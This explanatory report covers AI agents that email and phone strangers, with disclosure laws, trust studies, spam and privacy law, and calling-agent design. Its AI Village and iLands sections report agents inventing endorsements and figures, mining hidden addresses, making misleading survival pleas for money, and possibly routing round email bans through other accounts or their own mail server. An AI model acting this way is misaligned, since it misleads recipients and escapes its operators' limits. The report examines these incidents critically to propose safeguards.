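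A stricter Californian bill would have required bots to identify themselves before interacting with anyone and to answer truthfully when asked (California Senate Judiciary Committee, *AB 410*, 2025). It stalled in committee in August 2025 (CalMatters, *AB 410*, 2025).

Newer state laws mostly concern companion chatbots, which simulate a lasting relationship with their user. Tech Policy Press' *What 12 State Companion Bot Laws Demand of AI Providers* found that all 12 laws require providers to tell users they are talking to an AI. Some don't take effect until 2027. The laws protect the person who chose the chatbot, and many exempt bots that businesses use only for tasks such as customer service.

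Federal law also bans deceptive commercial practices in general. Lawyers at DLA Piper think this ban will often require a company to disclose that it is using a chatbot, but only if the chatbot's presence is unexpected and likely to affect what a consumer does.

### Few developers document whether their agents identify themselves

Before Article 50 applied, developers published little about whether their agents tell people they are AI. For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) collected public information on 30 widely used agents up to the end of 2025. For 21 agents, they found no documentation that the agent tells users or other people by default that it is an AI. Companies that sell agents to businesses generally left disclosure to the customer.

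The researchers read documents and didn't test how the agents behaved, so some of the 21 may identify themselves as AI even though their developers haven't documented it. Companies had four weeks to correct the entries, but only four of the 30 sent substantive comments. The evidence is therefore too weak to support the summary's claim that most agents don't disclose that they are AI. The figure also predates the EU duty, so it doesn't measure how well providers comply now.

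An agent can identify itself to a website without identifying itself to a person. ChatGPT agent, since withdrawn, added a cryptographic signature to its web requests, so a site could check where they came from. No other agent in the index did this. But if ChatGPT agent submitted a "request a quote" form, the employee reading it wouldn't see the signature. The website's owner could pass the information on, but it would be simpler for the agent to write "sent by an AI agent for Priya Shah" in the message field.

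### Comments to an air regulator in residents' names

The South Coast Air Quality Management District regulates air quality for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles. In June 2025, its board voted 7–5 against new emission rules for gas furnaces and water heaters, after receiving more than 20,000 public comments against them (Society of Environmental Journalists' *Did Fake Comments Sink SoCal Clean Heat Rules?*).

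A Los Angeles Times investigation, republished by Government Technology, used public records to show that more than 20,000 opposing comments came through CiviClick, a company that advertises an AI-powered campaign platform. Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, took credit for the campaign. When the regulator's staff contacted a sample of the supposed authors, at least three said they hadn't written to the agency or didn't know about the message, according to CleanTechnica's *Advocates call on California Attorney General, LA District Attorney to investigate* (2026).

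Three denials are enough to justify an investigation, but not to estimate how many comments were false. Public Comment Search's *Was an AI-generated public comment filed in your name?*, a database where residents can look up their names, says only that people "may or may not have authorized" the comments. The vote was close, but that doesn't prove the comments decided it. Many of the public accusations come from groups that wanted the rules to pass. In March 2026, California lawmakers asked the state's attorney general to investigate (Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026)).

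If the denials are accurate, these residents were impersonated, even if they would have agreed with the comments. Disclosing the AI wouldn't have solved the problem, because "An AI wrote this for Maria Lopez" is still false if Maria Lopez never asked for it. The impersonation also harms residents who did write, because officials may now discount their comments.

California's bot law probably doesn't cover such a campaign, because the comments weren't selling anything and a board's vote isn't an election. Laws against fraud or impersonation might apply.

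A campaign tool can avoid the problem by showing each resident the exact comment and submitting it only after they approve it from an address they control. It should keep a record of the approval. The regulator can also email a sample of the commenters, as this one did, but before the board votes.

Planning Magazine describes a British service that lets someone register an objection to, for example, housing projects, then automatically sends their comment to every project under review. The person asked for this, so it isn't impersonation, but they may not have looked at each project. A planning officer may assume they have, so the comment should mention that it was sent automatically.

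### Disclosure tends to lower trust

Users have a reason to hide that an AI is writing, since people tend to trust a writer less when they know. *The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments in which participants judged people or firms that did or didn't disclose using AI. Disclosure lowered trust by about 16% for a professor who used AI in grading and by about 20% for a graphic designer. Softer wording, such as adding that a human had checked the work, didn't remove the effect. But trust fell further when somebody else revealed the AI use. Hiding an agent therefore preserves trust only if nobody finds out, which is unlikely in a long correspondence.

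The loss seems to be greatest for personal messages. Cardon and Coman (2025) asked 1,100 professionals to judge congratulatory emails written with different amounts of AI help. 83% considered a supervisor sincere when the supervisor had used a little help, compared with 40% to 52% when the supervisor had used a lot. In nine studies with 6,282 participants, Rubin and colleagues (2025) found that people rated AI-written replies as more empathetic when they believed a human had written them. This fits the birthday and condolence examples, where the recipient cares who wrote the message.

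None of these studies measured how many people answer a labelled email from an agent. A heating firm that wants work may not care whether an agent wrote the enquiry, as long as the customer is real. But it may be less likely to answer if it suspects the agent has written to thirty other firms. Naming the customer and saying how many firms the agent has contacted might help, though this is a guess that a developer could easily test.

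### A label doesn't make an email welcome

Disclosing that an AI wrote an unwanted email doesn't necessarily make it more welcome. In *I Posted on Hacker News. Two AI Agents Emailed Me*, JayJay describes two sales emails he received after mentioning his database software on a discussion site. One agent offered a $20 report on his competitors, and the other questioned his pricing. Both said they were AI agents. JayJay preferred this to an automated email that pretended to be personal, but he still had to spend time reading messages that had taken the senders almost no effort to write.

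Neither email, as he quotes it, named a person responsible for it. One agent signed as "Razzlo" and named the platform it ran on. The other signed as the marketing agent of a company that it said was run by its own agents. Knowing that an AI was writing mattered less to him than knowing who was responsible, because he could already judge the offers from the text but had no person to contact if he wanted the emails to stop.

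Labels can also become so familiar that people stop reading them. The European Commission warns of this "banner blindness" and recommends fitting the notice to the situation. Many office emails, for example, end with a long confidentiality notice that most readers skip. People are more likely to read a label if it is short and tells them something they can use, such as whether the user has seen the message and what the agent may agree to. The software should fill in those details from its own records, because the model might write that the user approved something they didn't.

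The notice should go in two places. The first line of the email can be "I'm an AI agent writing for Priya Shah", so that the firm knows before it reads the request. The signature can then name the product, the person responsible and a way to reach her without going through the agent. Priya has to agree to share her phone number first. If she had sent the email without reading it, the signature might look like this:

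> Claude, an AI agent acting for Priya Shah
> Priya is responsible for this email but has not read it.
> I can ask for prices and suggest times. Only Priya can accept a quote.
> To speak to Priya, call 020 7946 0123.

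## Contacting people who have not agreed to it

JayJay received two unwanted emails from agents. In September 2026, the philosopher Jeff Sebo counted about 40 in a week. Nobody had asked Sebo whether he wanted them, and the agents' users couldn't consent on his behalf.

### AI Village emails charities and journalists

Sage, a non-profit, has run an experiment called AI Village since April 2025. It gives each agent in a group a computer, an email account and access to a shared chat, then sets the agents a goal, usually for a week. Tekofsky explains in *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* that ordinary AI tests measure narrow skills under controlled conditions, and that the project is meant to find behaviour those tests might miss.

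One goal given to AI agents in 2025 was to "reduce global poverty as much as you can". Claude Opus 4.1 built a web tool that checked which benefits a person could claim, and several Claude models emailed charities about it. For another goal, they built a daily word puzzle and wrote to games journalists and podcast hosts.

*What Do We Tell the Humans?* (Tekofsky) reports that four Claude models tried to send about 300 emails in two weeks, and that most of the emails contained false statements. The agents had made up most of the addresses, so only a few dozen emails reached anyone. An earlier version of the post said that the agents had "sent" about 300, and *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”* (Willison, 2025) quoted that wording.

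Many of the false claims began with refusals from Heifer International, an anti-poverty charity and the only one to answer. Two of its representatives separately turned the tool down. Claude Sonnet 4.5 took a polite refusal as proof that Heifer had reviewed the tool, and told the other agents that this was "social proof". It later wrote to charities that a senior director at Heifer had tested the tool. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote that Heifer had adopted it. Opus 4.1 had correctly understood the refusal it received and still had it in its notes, but later told people that Heifer was using the tool around the world.

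The agents' first emails about the puzzle were mostly accurate, but after five or ten, the agents were adding invented player numbers and testimonials. Tekofsky found no sign in the models' written reasoning that they intended to lie. The effect on Heifer was the same either way, because the agents were using its name to promote something it had declined.

Gemini 2.5 Pro sent seven emails, all truthful. These models are all old now, and newer ones may make up less, though a truthful email can still be unwelcome.

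### The Christmas thank-you notes

On 22 December 2025, the organisers asked ten agents to do as many "random acts of kindness" as they could in a week. They told the agents that an act would count only with confirmation that the person appreciated it (AI Digest, *Do random acts of kindness!*, 2025).

At least one agent overlooked that condition. A log that Willison extracted from the project's website shows that Claude Opus 4.5 emailed a thank-you note to Rob Pike, who helped create the programming language Go, and marked the act as complete once Gmail displayed "Message sent". The agent had found his address by adding ".patch" to the web address of a change to Go's code, which reveals the author's email address even if their profile hides it. In the previous half hour, it had thanked two other well-known programmers, Anders Hejlsberg and Guido van Rossum.

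Pike posted a furious response on the social network Bluesky. Another programmer, Dan Abramov, told the agents that spamming people was not a kindness, and van Rossum replied only "Stop." AI Digest's summary lists 157 acts by Christmas Day but also refers to hundreds of emails. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the summary, which carries a warning that it may contain mistakes. It mentions one warm reply, from someone with a chair-caning business.

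Adam Binksmith, a co-creator of the project, replied to Willison that the agents hadn't emailed many people until recently, so the organisers hadn't really considered what to do about it. The agents had email accounts because the project studies real-world tasks, such as running a shop or organising an event. Binksmith thought the emails had wasted very little time, but he conceded that the organisers should probably have acted earlier, when the agents began writing to organisations about poverty.

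On 26 December, the organisers changed the agents' prompt to forbid unsolicited email. The agents then started preparing contributions to other people's software projects, and the organisers told them not to do that either.

Willison first thought a prompt was a poor solution because the organisers could disable the accounts instead. He then realised that agents with full control of a computer could open a free webmail account elsewhere.

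Binksmith's *How the AI Village works* describes the approval system the project now uses. Before contacting anyone who has not written to it first, an agent must submit the recipient and the text to the organisers, who approve the message only if it would be of substantial value to the recipient. They introduced the system because agents often overestimated that value or didn't consider it. If the organisers refuse a request, the system instructs the agent not to send the message but does not technically prevent it from doing so.

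### iLands agents look for paying customers

On iLands, a platform that launched a wave of emails in summer 2026, users create agents that are supposed to earn their own running costs, which they pay in platform credits called tokens. According to a post by the founder, Kaixin Tang, that Smith (2026) shared, 1,000 tokens cover about $1 of computing, a new agent starts with 3,000 to 10,000, and the average agent spends about 230 a day. At that rate, an agent that earns nothing would run out in roughly two to six weeks. Tang said there were more than 27,000 agents.

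Many agents looked for customers by email. Ernie Smith, a freelance writer, received more than a dozen emails in three days from agents offering to do research for about $25 (Tedium's *The Worst Spam Emails* (2026)). One email began by correcting a poem on his website's error page. Smith was particularly annoyed that the agents were competing for the kind of work he earns his living from.

Others appealed to pity. *AI Has Learned to Panhandle* (Tangermann, 2026) describes an agent called Yun, whose profile picture looked like a child and who called finding work "a survival mechanic for me". According to Tang's post, an agent with no tokens enters "Deep Rest", from which it can recover, so the appeal was misleading even under the platform's own rules.

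Sebo studies AI consciousness and welfare at New York University. He told Koebler (2026, *AI Agent Platform Reinvents Spam, Floods Inboxes Worldwide*) that nearly all of the roughly 40 emails began with his research. Some only asked questions, but most wanted a donation or offered work for pay.

Tang apologized to Sebo. He said the company had found no instruction from the platform and no human coordination behind the emails, but that the burden on recipients was "just as real". iLands added a link that lets people unsubscribe from all of its agents at once. In mid-September, it was still considering rate limits, controls to stop contact, and a check for several agents writing to the same person.

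If Tang is right, the philosopher could receive 40 emails without any one agent doing anything excessive, because many agents looked for somebody who might care whether an AI keeps running and found the same person.

### Single agents writing to experts

An individual can produce similar emails with very little software. In February 2026, an agent running on Claude Sonnet emailed the philosopher Henry Shevlin about one of his papers. It also emailed researchers at Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Alexander Yue, a student at Stanford, had built the agent in 306 lines of code and told it to decide for itself what to do, according to Fast Company's *What happens when an AI agent decides to email you*. Shevlin thought the email was quite sophisticated and answered it, but the agent couldn't read his reply. Yue didn't publicly identify himself for most of a month.

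The Tom's Guide article *This isn’t a Turing test scenario* reports that another agent asked the Oxford researcher Toby Ord to help pay for its continued existence.

*AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces in full two emails that agents sent to the security expert Bruce Schneier. One agent wrote that it had 24 hours to turn $4.75 into $10 and had set up its own mail server. The other had surveyed traps for bots in websites' sign-up forms. Neither tried to sell him anything. Schneier called the emails "vaguely coherent" and said that plenty of humans also write to him with random security problems.

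### Why someone has to limit contact

The complaint against such emails can be set out as an argument:

1. Contact uses the recipient's time and attention.
2. The user's consent doesn't cover the recipient.
3. An agent cuts the cost of writing a message but not the cost of reading it.
4. So someone has to limit how many messages agents send.

Suppose an agent sends 10,000 emails and each recipient spends 30 seconds on one. That comes to 300,000 seconds, or about 83 hours, which is two full working weeks. The comparison with a human writer shows why the third premise matters. It assumes that a person needs five minutes to write each email, and ten minutes to give an agent the whole job:

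| Who writes the 10,000 emails | Human time spent sending | Human time spent reading |
|---|---|---|
| A person | 833 hours | 83 hours |
| An agent | 10 minutes | 83 hours |

Writing an individual email takes a person ten times as long as reading it takes the recipient, so very few people would write 10,000. An agent removes that limit even when it works slowly, because no person has to spend the time. Claude Opus 4.5 took about 15 minutes on each of its Christmas emails because it had to click through Gmail.

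The 30 seconds is an assumption. Many people would delete the email after reading the subject line, but a charity that took the claim about Heifer seriously might spend an hour on the tool.

Emailing someone without their consent isn't wrong in itself, since nobody needs permission to write a first letter. But without that consent, the user's confirmation isn't enough, because the user can check the address, text and attachments and still approve a message the recipient would rather not get.

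The conclusion also depends on the unstated premise that recipients can't easily protect themselves. Shevlin suggested that he might need his own agent to filter his mail. A filter would help, but he would have to pay for it, and it would sometimes discard a message he wanted. The sender's software can count outgoing emails at almost no cost, so it makes more sense to put the limit in that software.

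Willison would go further and have a human make every decision to contact a stranger. This rule would have prevented the email to Pike. But someone who tells an agent to write to 500 bloggers has also made a decision, so the rule limits volume only if a human decides on each recipient separately.

### Three replies to the argument

People were sending unsolicited email long before agents existed. *Laying it on thick* (Sloan, 2026) describes a sharp rise in emails that seem to come from users asking an AI to customize each message and send it from their own accounts. Sloan dislikes these more than ordinary mass promotion because they fake a personal connection. His example suggests that a limit on unsolicited messages should cover people who use agents to send bulk email, as well as agents that start on their own.

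Priya's enquiries to heating firms are also unsolicited. But she contacts only three firms, and they publish an address for enquiries because they want customers to write, so the argument is not a reason for her to stop.

A second reply is that some messages are welcome. Shevlin was interested enough to answer, and a warning about a serious security flaw could be worth far more than 30 seconds of the recipient's time. (Unrequested reports to authorities raise other problems.) But if 1% of the 10,000 recipients are glad of the email, the other 9,900 spend a total of 82.5 hours on it, and each of the 100 would have to gain a benefit worth about 50 minutes to make up for that. An agent would need to choose its recipients well, and the AI Village organisers found that their agents were bad at judging what a message was worth to someone else.

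Binksmith made a version of the third reply, that each email is a very small burden. He was right about the time, since 157 emails at 30 seconds each would take 79 minutes in total. But Pike was angry because a machine had thanked him and he despises the industry that built it. In *Legendary Dev Loses His Mind Over AI Agent’s Unsolicited ‘Act of Kindness’*, Hawking also quotes Binksmith's view that it is valuable to observe how agents pursue open-ended goals. That may be true, but it benefits the organisers and their readers, not Pike.

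Even short emails take up a lot of time when many agents contact the same people. The 40 emails Sebo received would have taken him about 20 minutes to read that week. At that rate, if each of the 27,000 agents on iLands sent one email a day, recipients would spend 225 hours a day reading them, and people who write about AI would probably get far more than their share.

### What spam law covers

In the United States, the main law on commercial email is the CAN-SPAM Act of 2003, which lets a business email people without their consent until they opt out. Each email must have accurate sender details and an honest subject line, make clear that it is an advertisement, give a postal address, and explain how to opt out. The sender must honor an opt-out within 10 business days. The act covers single emails as well as mass mailings, and it makes no exception for messages between businesses. Recipients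 generally can't sue under it, but regulators and internet providers can.

These rules apply only to email whose primary purpose is to advertise or promote a commercial product or service. An agent can therefore send thousands of thank-you notes without breaking the rules.

The United Kingdom is stricter than the United States about marketing to individuals. Under its Privacy and Electronic Communications Regulations, a sender normally needs prior consent, except for existing customers who have had a chance to refuse. Sole traders count as individuals but companies don't, so a sender can email marketing to a company without its consent. The British regulator's definition of marketing is also broader than the American one and includes promoting the aims of a charity or political party.

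The EU's ePrivacy Directive requires consent for marketing email to individuals but largely lets each country decide how to protect companies. Germany, for example, generally requires consent for marketing email to businesses too. Marketing calls have separate rules.

Applied to the two cases, the American and British rules would probably give these results:

| Email | CAN-SPAM | British consent rule |
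|---|---|---|
| AI Village: free benefits tool, to charities | Probably outside, since nothing is for sale | Doesn't protect charities that are companies |
| AI Village: free puzzle, to journalists | Probably outside, for the same reason | Could protect a freelancer, if the email counts as marketing |
| AI Village: thank-you notes | Outside | Probably outside |
| iLands: offers of paid work | Covered | Protects individuals |
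| iLands: questions about consciousness | Outside | Probably outside |

The thank-you note to Pike named AI Village and its website, but it would be hard to argue that promotion was its main purpose. Spam law is therefore least likely to cover the emails that caused the most anger. It may not cover false testimonials for a free tool either.

Smith, writing as an annoyed recipient and not as a lawyer, accused iLands of ignoring CAN-SPAM. The accusation is plausible for the offers of paid work, at least those sent before the company added the unsubscribe link.

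It is less clear who the sender is. CAN-SPAM exempts a company that only transmits email automatically to recipients someone else has chosen. If no human chose Sebo, as Tang's account suggests, iLands may struggle to claim that exemption. An opt-out also normally binds only the sender it was addressed to. If each iLands user counts as a separate sender, Sebo could in theory have to opt out 40 times. That is a good reason for the platform to offer a single opt-out link, even if the law doesn't require one.

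### Data protection and addresses found online

An email address that identifies a person is personal data under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and its British counterpart, even if anyone can find it online. An organization that has an agent collect such addresses needs a legal basis for using them. Without consent, it will usually rely on "legitimate interests", which requires it to weigh its own purpose against the person's interests and reasonable expectations.

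The agent found Pike's address in a record of code changes, which would count against it in that weighing. A programmer whose address appears there can expect questions about the code, but not a Christmas greeting from an agent in someone's experiment. Writing to an address on a firm's "contact us" page is much easier to justify.

The organization must also tell people who it is, why it is using their data and where it got the data, no later than its first message to them. If someone objects to direct marketing, it must stop, because that right is absolute. The other duties don't depend on whether the email is an advertisement, so they can apply where spam law doesn't.

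The GDPR exempts purely personal activity, which should cover Priya's search for a heating engineer. It applies to organizations outside the EU mainly when they offer goods or services to people there or monitor their behaviour, so an American project that sends one thank-you note to a programmer in Paris may fall outside it.

### Are the recipients research subjects?

AI Village is an experiment, and its organisers had asked the agents to find out whether people appreciated what the agents did. The people the agents contacted therefore seem to have been subjects who never agreed to take part.

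Under the US rules for federally funded research, a living person is a human subject if a researcher obtains information about them, for example by interacting with them, and studies that information. AI Village's organisers could say they were studying the agents, not Pike. These rules also may not apply to a privately funded project at all. So AI Village probably had no legal duty to get approval from an ethics board.

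Ethics boards have accepted similar reasoning before, with poor results. In 2021, researchers at Princeton and Radboud universities posed as members of the public and emailed thousands of websites to ask how they handled requests under privacy law. Princeton's board had decided that this wasn't research on human subjects because the study was about websites, even though people would have to read the emails. Some people who ran small sites took the emails for legal threats, and the researchers stopped sending them and apologized.

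The case for treating AI Village's recipients as subjects is stronger in one respect, because anyone who answered, even just to complain, would become part of the public record. The email to Pike ended with a notice that all conversations with the agent are published online by default, and van Rossum's "Stop" is now on the project's timeline. Shevlin had even less information, since he didn't know who was running Yue's experiment.

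Researchers could avoid most of this by recruiting people who agree to receive emails from agents. Volunteers would probably be more patient than strangers, so researchers would learn less about how the public reacts. But the organisers mainly wanted to see what agents do with an open-ended goal, and they could also have learned that by holding the outgoing emails and studying the drafts. After the complaints, the agents built a prototype of a website where people could ask for help, but they had not received approval for it when the week's goal ended.

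### How to contact strangers responsibly

**Each message needs a reason specific to its recipient.** Personal details in the opening line aren't enough, because a model can produce them for anyone. For example, Sonnet 4.5 told the makers of a games channel that it had followed them "for years". A better test is to complete the sentence "This person would want the message because…" without mentioning what the sender wants. If the recipient hasn't invited such messages, a human should check the answer.

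The agent should also look for a published contact policy, which agents can already do. *An “AI Agent” is begging us to buy their D&D module* (Codega, 2026) follows the public notes of Valdris, an iLands agent that was trying to sell a fantasy game adventure. Valdris read one site's guidelines, learned that the site didn't accept AI-generated work, and didn't email the site.

An agent should send each recipient only one message and take silence as a no. The limit has to cover everyone working for the same operator. Otherwise a recipient may have to refuse more than once, as Heifer did with two AI Village agents. An operator with several agents should assign each recipient to one of them.

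**Agents need a shared stop list.** When Codega's publication, Rascal, told the agent Valdris about its policy against AI, Valdris recorded that "*Rascal News* said no today". That note might stop Valdris from writing again, but it wouldn't necessarily stop any of the other 27,000 agents. An agent's own notes are also unreliable, because agents such as those in AI Village periodically shorten their memories and can lose details.

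The list therefore belongs in the sending software, outside any agent's memory:

- The software adds an address when someone clicks "unsubscribe" or replies with anything that might mean "stop". If a reply is ambiguous, it holds further messages until a person has read it.
- If an organization refuses, the software blocks its whole domain, unless the domain belongs to a public mail service such as Gmail.
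- It checks the list immediately before every send, so that a refusal also stops messages already waiting in the outbox.
- Agents can add entries but can't remove them.
- A public form lets people join the list before any agent has written to them.

Someone who asks an organization to delete their data may be surprised that it keeps their address on a stop list. The software can instead store a fingerprint of the address, which is enough to recognize the address later. The organization should explain why it keeps the entry and use it only for that purpose.

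**Platforms should limit messages by recipient as well as by sender.** A cap of one email per agent per day would still let iLands send 27,000 emails a day, and all of them could go to Sebo. If the platform allowed only one new agent a month to contact any given person, he would have received one email that week instead of about 40. The software should also stop an agent after a few messages bounce. Most of the addresses in the AI Village outreach didn't exist, so a limit of five bounces would probably have ended it early.

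These limits work only if the agent can't send mail by another route. The agent that wrote to Schneier said it had built its own mail server. An operator who gives an agent a whole computer should block outgoing mail connections and access to webmail sites, except through the software that enforces the limits.

**An agent's emails should name a person who can stop it.** Some people blamed Anthropic for the Christmas emails because they bore the name "Claude Opus 4.5", but Anthropic had no part in running the experiment. The person named has to read replies while the agent is running, including on Christmas Day, and be able to pause every agent at once. An agent that can't receive replies, like Yue's, shouldn't write to strangers, because they couldn't tell it to stop.

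## Making phone calls

A phone call interrupts whoever answers it, unlike an unwanted email, which can wait in an inbox. Calls are also harder for the user to control, because the agent speaks each sentence almost as soon as it composes it. Most of the checks that work for email therefore have to happen before the agent dials.

### How a calling agent works

Suppose Priya's agent phones a heating firm to arrange the repair. Most calling agents work in four steps:

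1. The agent's software asks a telephone service to dial the number. Twilio's *AI agents guides* cover one such service, which can pass the audio of a live call to other software for transcription.
2. Speech recognition turns what the firm's employee says into text.
3. A language model reads the text and writes a reply. It can also make a tool call first, for example to look up a free afternoon.
4. Speech synthesis turns the reply into sound. It works out the pronunciation, then the stress, intonation and pace.

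Some newer agents replace the last three steps with one speech-to-speech model. This is usually faster, and the model can pick up on tone as well as words. But the four-step design is easier to control because the reply exists as text before anyone hears it, so software can block a sentence that contains a card number, for example. With a speech-to-speech model, the text may not be ready until after the words have been spoken.

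Each part of the chain adds delay. *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) notes that long pauses break the flow of a conversation and can make the other person uncomfortable. According to *Google Duplex* (Leviathan and Matias, 2018), Google's early calling system Duplex could answer a simple "hello?" in under a tenth of a second by skipping its main model and using a faster, less reliable one. The lower reliability is acceptable for a greeting, but not for discussing a price.

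People also interrupt, so the agent has to stop talking when the employee cuts in, and its software has to record how much of the sentence it had said. If the agent was saying "Priya is free on Tuesday, but only after three" and the employee cut in after "Tuesday", a transcript with the whole sentence will mislead both the model and Priya. Even a sentence that both sides hear can be ambiguous. Leviathan and Matias give the example of "OK for 4", which in a restaurant can mean the time or the number of guests.

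### Working out who has picked up

In *FEND*, Kumar, Agrawal and Sachdeva (2026) examined 1,000 random calls made by their company's voice agents. A person answered 48.1% of them, voicemail 44.6%, another AI 6.9% and an automated menu 0.4%. Other callers will see a different mix, and an agent that phones businesses will probably reach more automated menus.

An agent that mistakes a person for a machine may hang up on them or read out a message while they are talking. In a test on public recordings, the open-source telephone program Asterisk labelled 65.8% of live people as machines, because its standard settings classify a greeting much longer than "Hello?" as a machine. Kumar and colleagues built a system that classifies whoever answers as a person unless it finds evidence otherwise. Its voicemail detection made no such mistakes on the same recordings, but the system mislabelled 7 of 241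 people in the company's own calls.

The AI was much worse at recognizing other AIs, and mistook 18 of 35 for voicemail. AIs that answer calls are often screening them for someone who might still come to the phone. The best clue that a voice was synthetic was its rhythm, because synthetic speech has shorter gaps between words than human speech.

### What the user can approve before the call

Pausing the call so that Priya could approve each sentence would make it unbearable for the employee. She can approve a brief instead:

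| Item | Priya's brief | How to enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Number | The one on the firm's website | The software dials only this number |
| Purpose | Arrange a visit to look at the boiler | The model has to stick to it |
| Facts it may share | Name, address, boiler model | The model gets no other facts about Priya |
| Limits on agreement | Weekdays after three; call-out fee up to £80; no repairs | The model has to stick to them, and software can warn Priya if the transcript shows a higher price |
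| Voicemail | Leave a name and callback number, but not the address | The software plays a fixed message |

Withholding facts is the most reliable of these controls, because the agent can't reveal what it doesn't have. The limits on what the agent may agree to are weaker, because they depend on the model following them. A spoken "yes" can form a contract, as a written one can. For anything outside the brief, the agent should say that it has to ask Priya and will call back.

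Before Google calls businesses for someone using its search engine, that person must confirm that Google may call and may share the details they entered, according to Search Engine Journal.

Before hanging up, the agent should repeat the date, time, address and fee, and ask the other party to confirm them. This takes a few seconds and catches errors that Priya couldn't find by reading the brief.

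### From Duplex to Google's current calls

Google presented Duplex in May 2018 with recordings of it phoning to book a hair appointment and a restaurant table. Duplex said "um" and "uh", partly to cover its processing time. Leviathan and Matias of Google had promised to be clear about the purpose of each call, but the people who answered apparently didn't know they were talking to a machine.

The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci called this "horrifying" and objected particularly to the hesitation noises (Fortune (2018)). The Independent reported that others thought Google had built the system to deceive. Two days after the presentation, Google promised that Duplex would identify itself.

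The company seems to have kept that promise in its later products. When it tested calls to garages and nail salons about prices, it said it would tell businesses that an AI was calling and let them opt out (Tom's Guide's *Hate phone calls?*).

Google now calls US businesses for people who use Search or Maps, except in Indiana, Louisiana, Minnesota, Montana and Nebraska. Google doesn't explain the exceptions, but state rules on automated calls are a plausible reason. It records the calls, avoids calling late at night or early in the morning, and limits how often it asks for the same information. A business can opt out by telling the caller, "Please stop calling my business," or by changing a setting in its Google profile.

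Letting people refuse during the call is a good design, because whoever answers may not have access to the profile. But the business still has to take at least one call or know about the setting. The opt-out also covers only Google, so a salon that wants no AI calls would have to refuse each company separately.

### Assistants that can place calls in late 2026

Google offers consumers three ways to have an AI phone a business:

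| Feature | Who can use it | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Calls from Search and Maps | People in most US states | Asks about prices, stock and waiting times, and books appointments |
| Call for Me, launched 24 September 2026 | US owners of a Pixel 11 phone with a paid Gemini subscription and a test version of Google's phone app | Gets through phone menus, waits on hold and speaks to staff |
| Tasks in Gemini, announced 17 November 2026 | Rolling out free in the US, Japan, Korea, Canada, Australia and India | Phones a business when an errand can't be done online |

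With Call for Me, the user can follow a live transcript and join the call at any time, and must take over for payments and health information (Chen (2026), in *Pixel 11 Owners Get Gemini Business Calling*). This gives the user back some of the control they lose when an agent calls for them, but only if they are watching. The list of six countries in Rosenberg (2026), *Your Next Caller Might Be an AI on Hold. Don't Hang Up*, is for the Tasks rollout as a whole, so calling may not start in all of them at the same time.

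Tasks uses a very different version of Duplex from the 2018 original, which had a separately trained model for each kind of call. *Google's Gemini Can Now Phone Businesses for You* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the new version runs on Gemini 4 models, accepts any errand the user can describe, and still identifies itself as automated. The old system's narrow training was also a safeguard, since a program that could only book tables couldn't agree to a boiler repair. With a general model, the user's instructions have to set those limits.

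Google may extend Call for Me to friends and family. *Forget booking restaurant reservations — Gemini could soon call your mom for you* (Schenck and AssembleDebug, 2026) reports signs of a feature that would call a contact to pass on news, or to ask questions and report the answers. OpenAI had still not released its calling feature for Android in late November.

### Does telling people put them off?

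*Machines vs. Humans* (Luo, Tong and colleagues, 2019) reports a field experiment from before large language models. The researchers randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers of a financial company to a sales call from either a person or a bot with a highly structured script. Some customers learned that the caller was a bot at the beginning or later, and others never did.

Bots that didn't identify themselves sold as much as proficient salespeople and four times as much as inexperienced ones. When the bot identified itself before the conversation, purchases fell by more than 79.7%. Customers were then curter with it and thought it knew less, although it was the same bot. Identifying the bot later reduced the drop in purchases, but by then customers had already had the conversation under a false impression.

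Disclosure had a much smaller effect in *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design*, a study by a Chinese research team working with a truck-sharing platform whose bot phoned 11,000 drivers. Drivers were about 11% less likely to respond if the bot identified itself as a bot at the start. Filler words, like the "ums" that angered Duplex's critics, made drivers more likely to respond, even when they knew it was a bot. The two experiments measured different outcomes, purchases and responses, and the drivers also had more reason to listen because the platform was calling about work.

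Newer sales research doesn't show how much disclosing that an agent is an AI reduces sales today. *Selling in the Wild* (2026), a field study of sales agents in website chats, had no undisclosed AI agent for comparison, because both of its AI agents identified themselves as AI in the greeting.

AI callers can also be worse than people at persuading someone to do something costly. *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studied calls to borrowers who were late with a payment, and found AI substantially less effective than human callers. A year later, borrowers first called by an AI had still repaid 1% less of the original late payment than those called only by humans.

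### Job interviews by an AI voice

Jabarian and Henkel tested a call that people wanted to receive, a job interview. They worked with a recruitment firm that was hiring for entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines. Between March and June 2025, the firm received 70,884 applications, of which 67,056 were eligible. It randomly assigned 40,103 of these to an AI interviewer, 13,557 to a human, and 13,396 to a choice between the two.

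The AI identified itself immediately and explained that a human would make the hiring decision. It followed the same interview guide as the recruiters, who then judged every applicant on the interview and a standardized test.

| Share of all applications in the group | Human interviewer | AI interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Received a job offer | 8.70% | 9.73% |
| Started the job | 5.63% | 6.62% |
| Still employed after a month | 4.62% | 5.42% |

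AI interviews led to 12% more offers than human ones, or about ten more per 1,000 applications. One likely reason is that the AI was more thorough. Half of its interviews covered ten or more of the 14 possible topics, compared with a quarter of the human ones. In a revised version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) report that the people hired after AI interviews were no less productive.

Among applicants who had a choice, 78% chose the AI. That figure may slightly overstate their preference for it, because the AI called anyone who didn't choose in time, explained how it worked and then asked which interviewer they wanted. Applicants with lower test scores were also more likely to choose the AI. In a follow-up described in Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring*, Jabarian and Pëllumb Reshidi modelled what happens if employers treat the choice as information about the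 applicant. In their model, weaker applicants end up worse off than if the firm had assigned interviewers at random.

Applicants refused to continue with the AI in 5% of its interviews, and it had technical problems in 7%. Applicants also found it less natural to talk to, although they were about as willing to recommend the firm.

These applicants had asked for an interview and knew that a person would decide on their application, whereas the customers in the sales experiment had not asked to be called. That difference, along with six years of improvements in the technology, may explain why disclosure did so little harm here. It also suggests that a heating firm will tolerate a call from a customer's AI that discloses it is an AI more readily than Priya would tolerate a call from an AI selling boilers.

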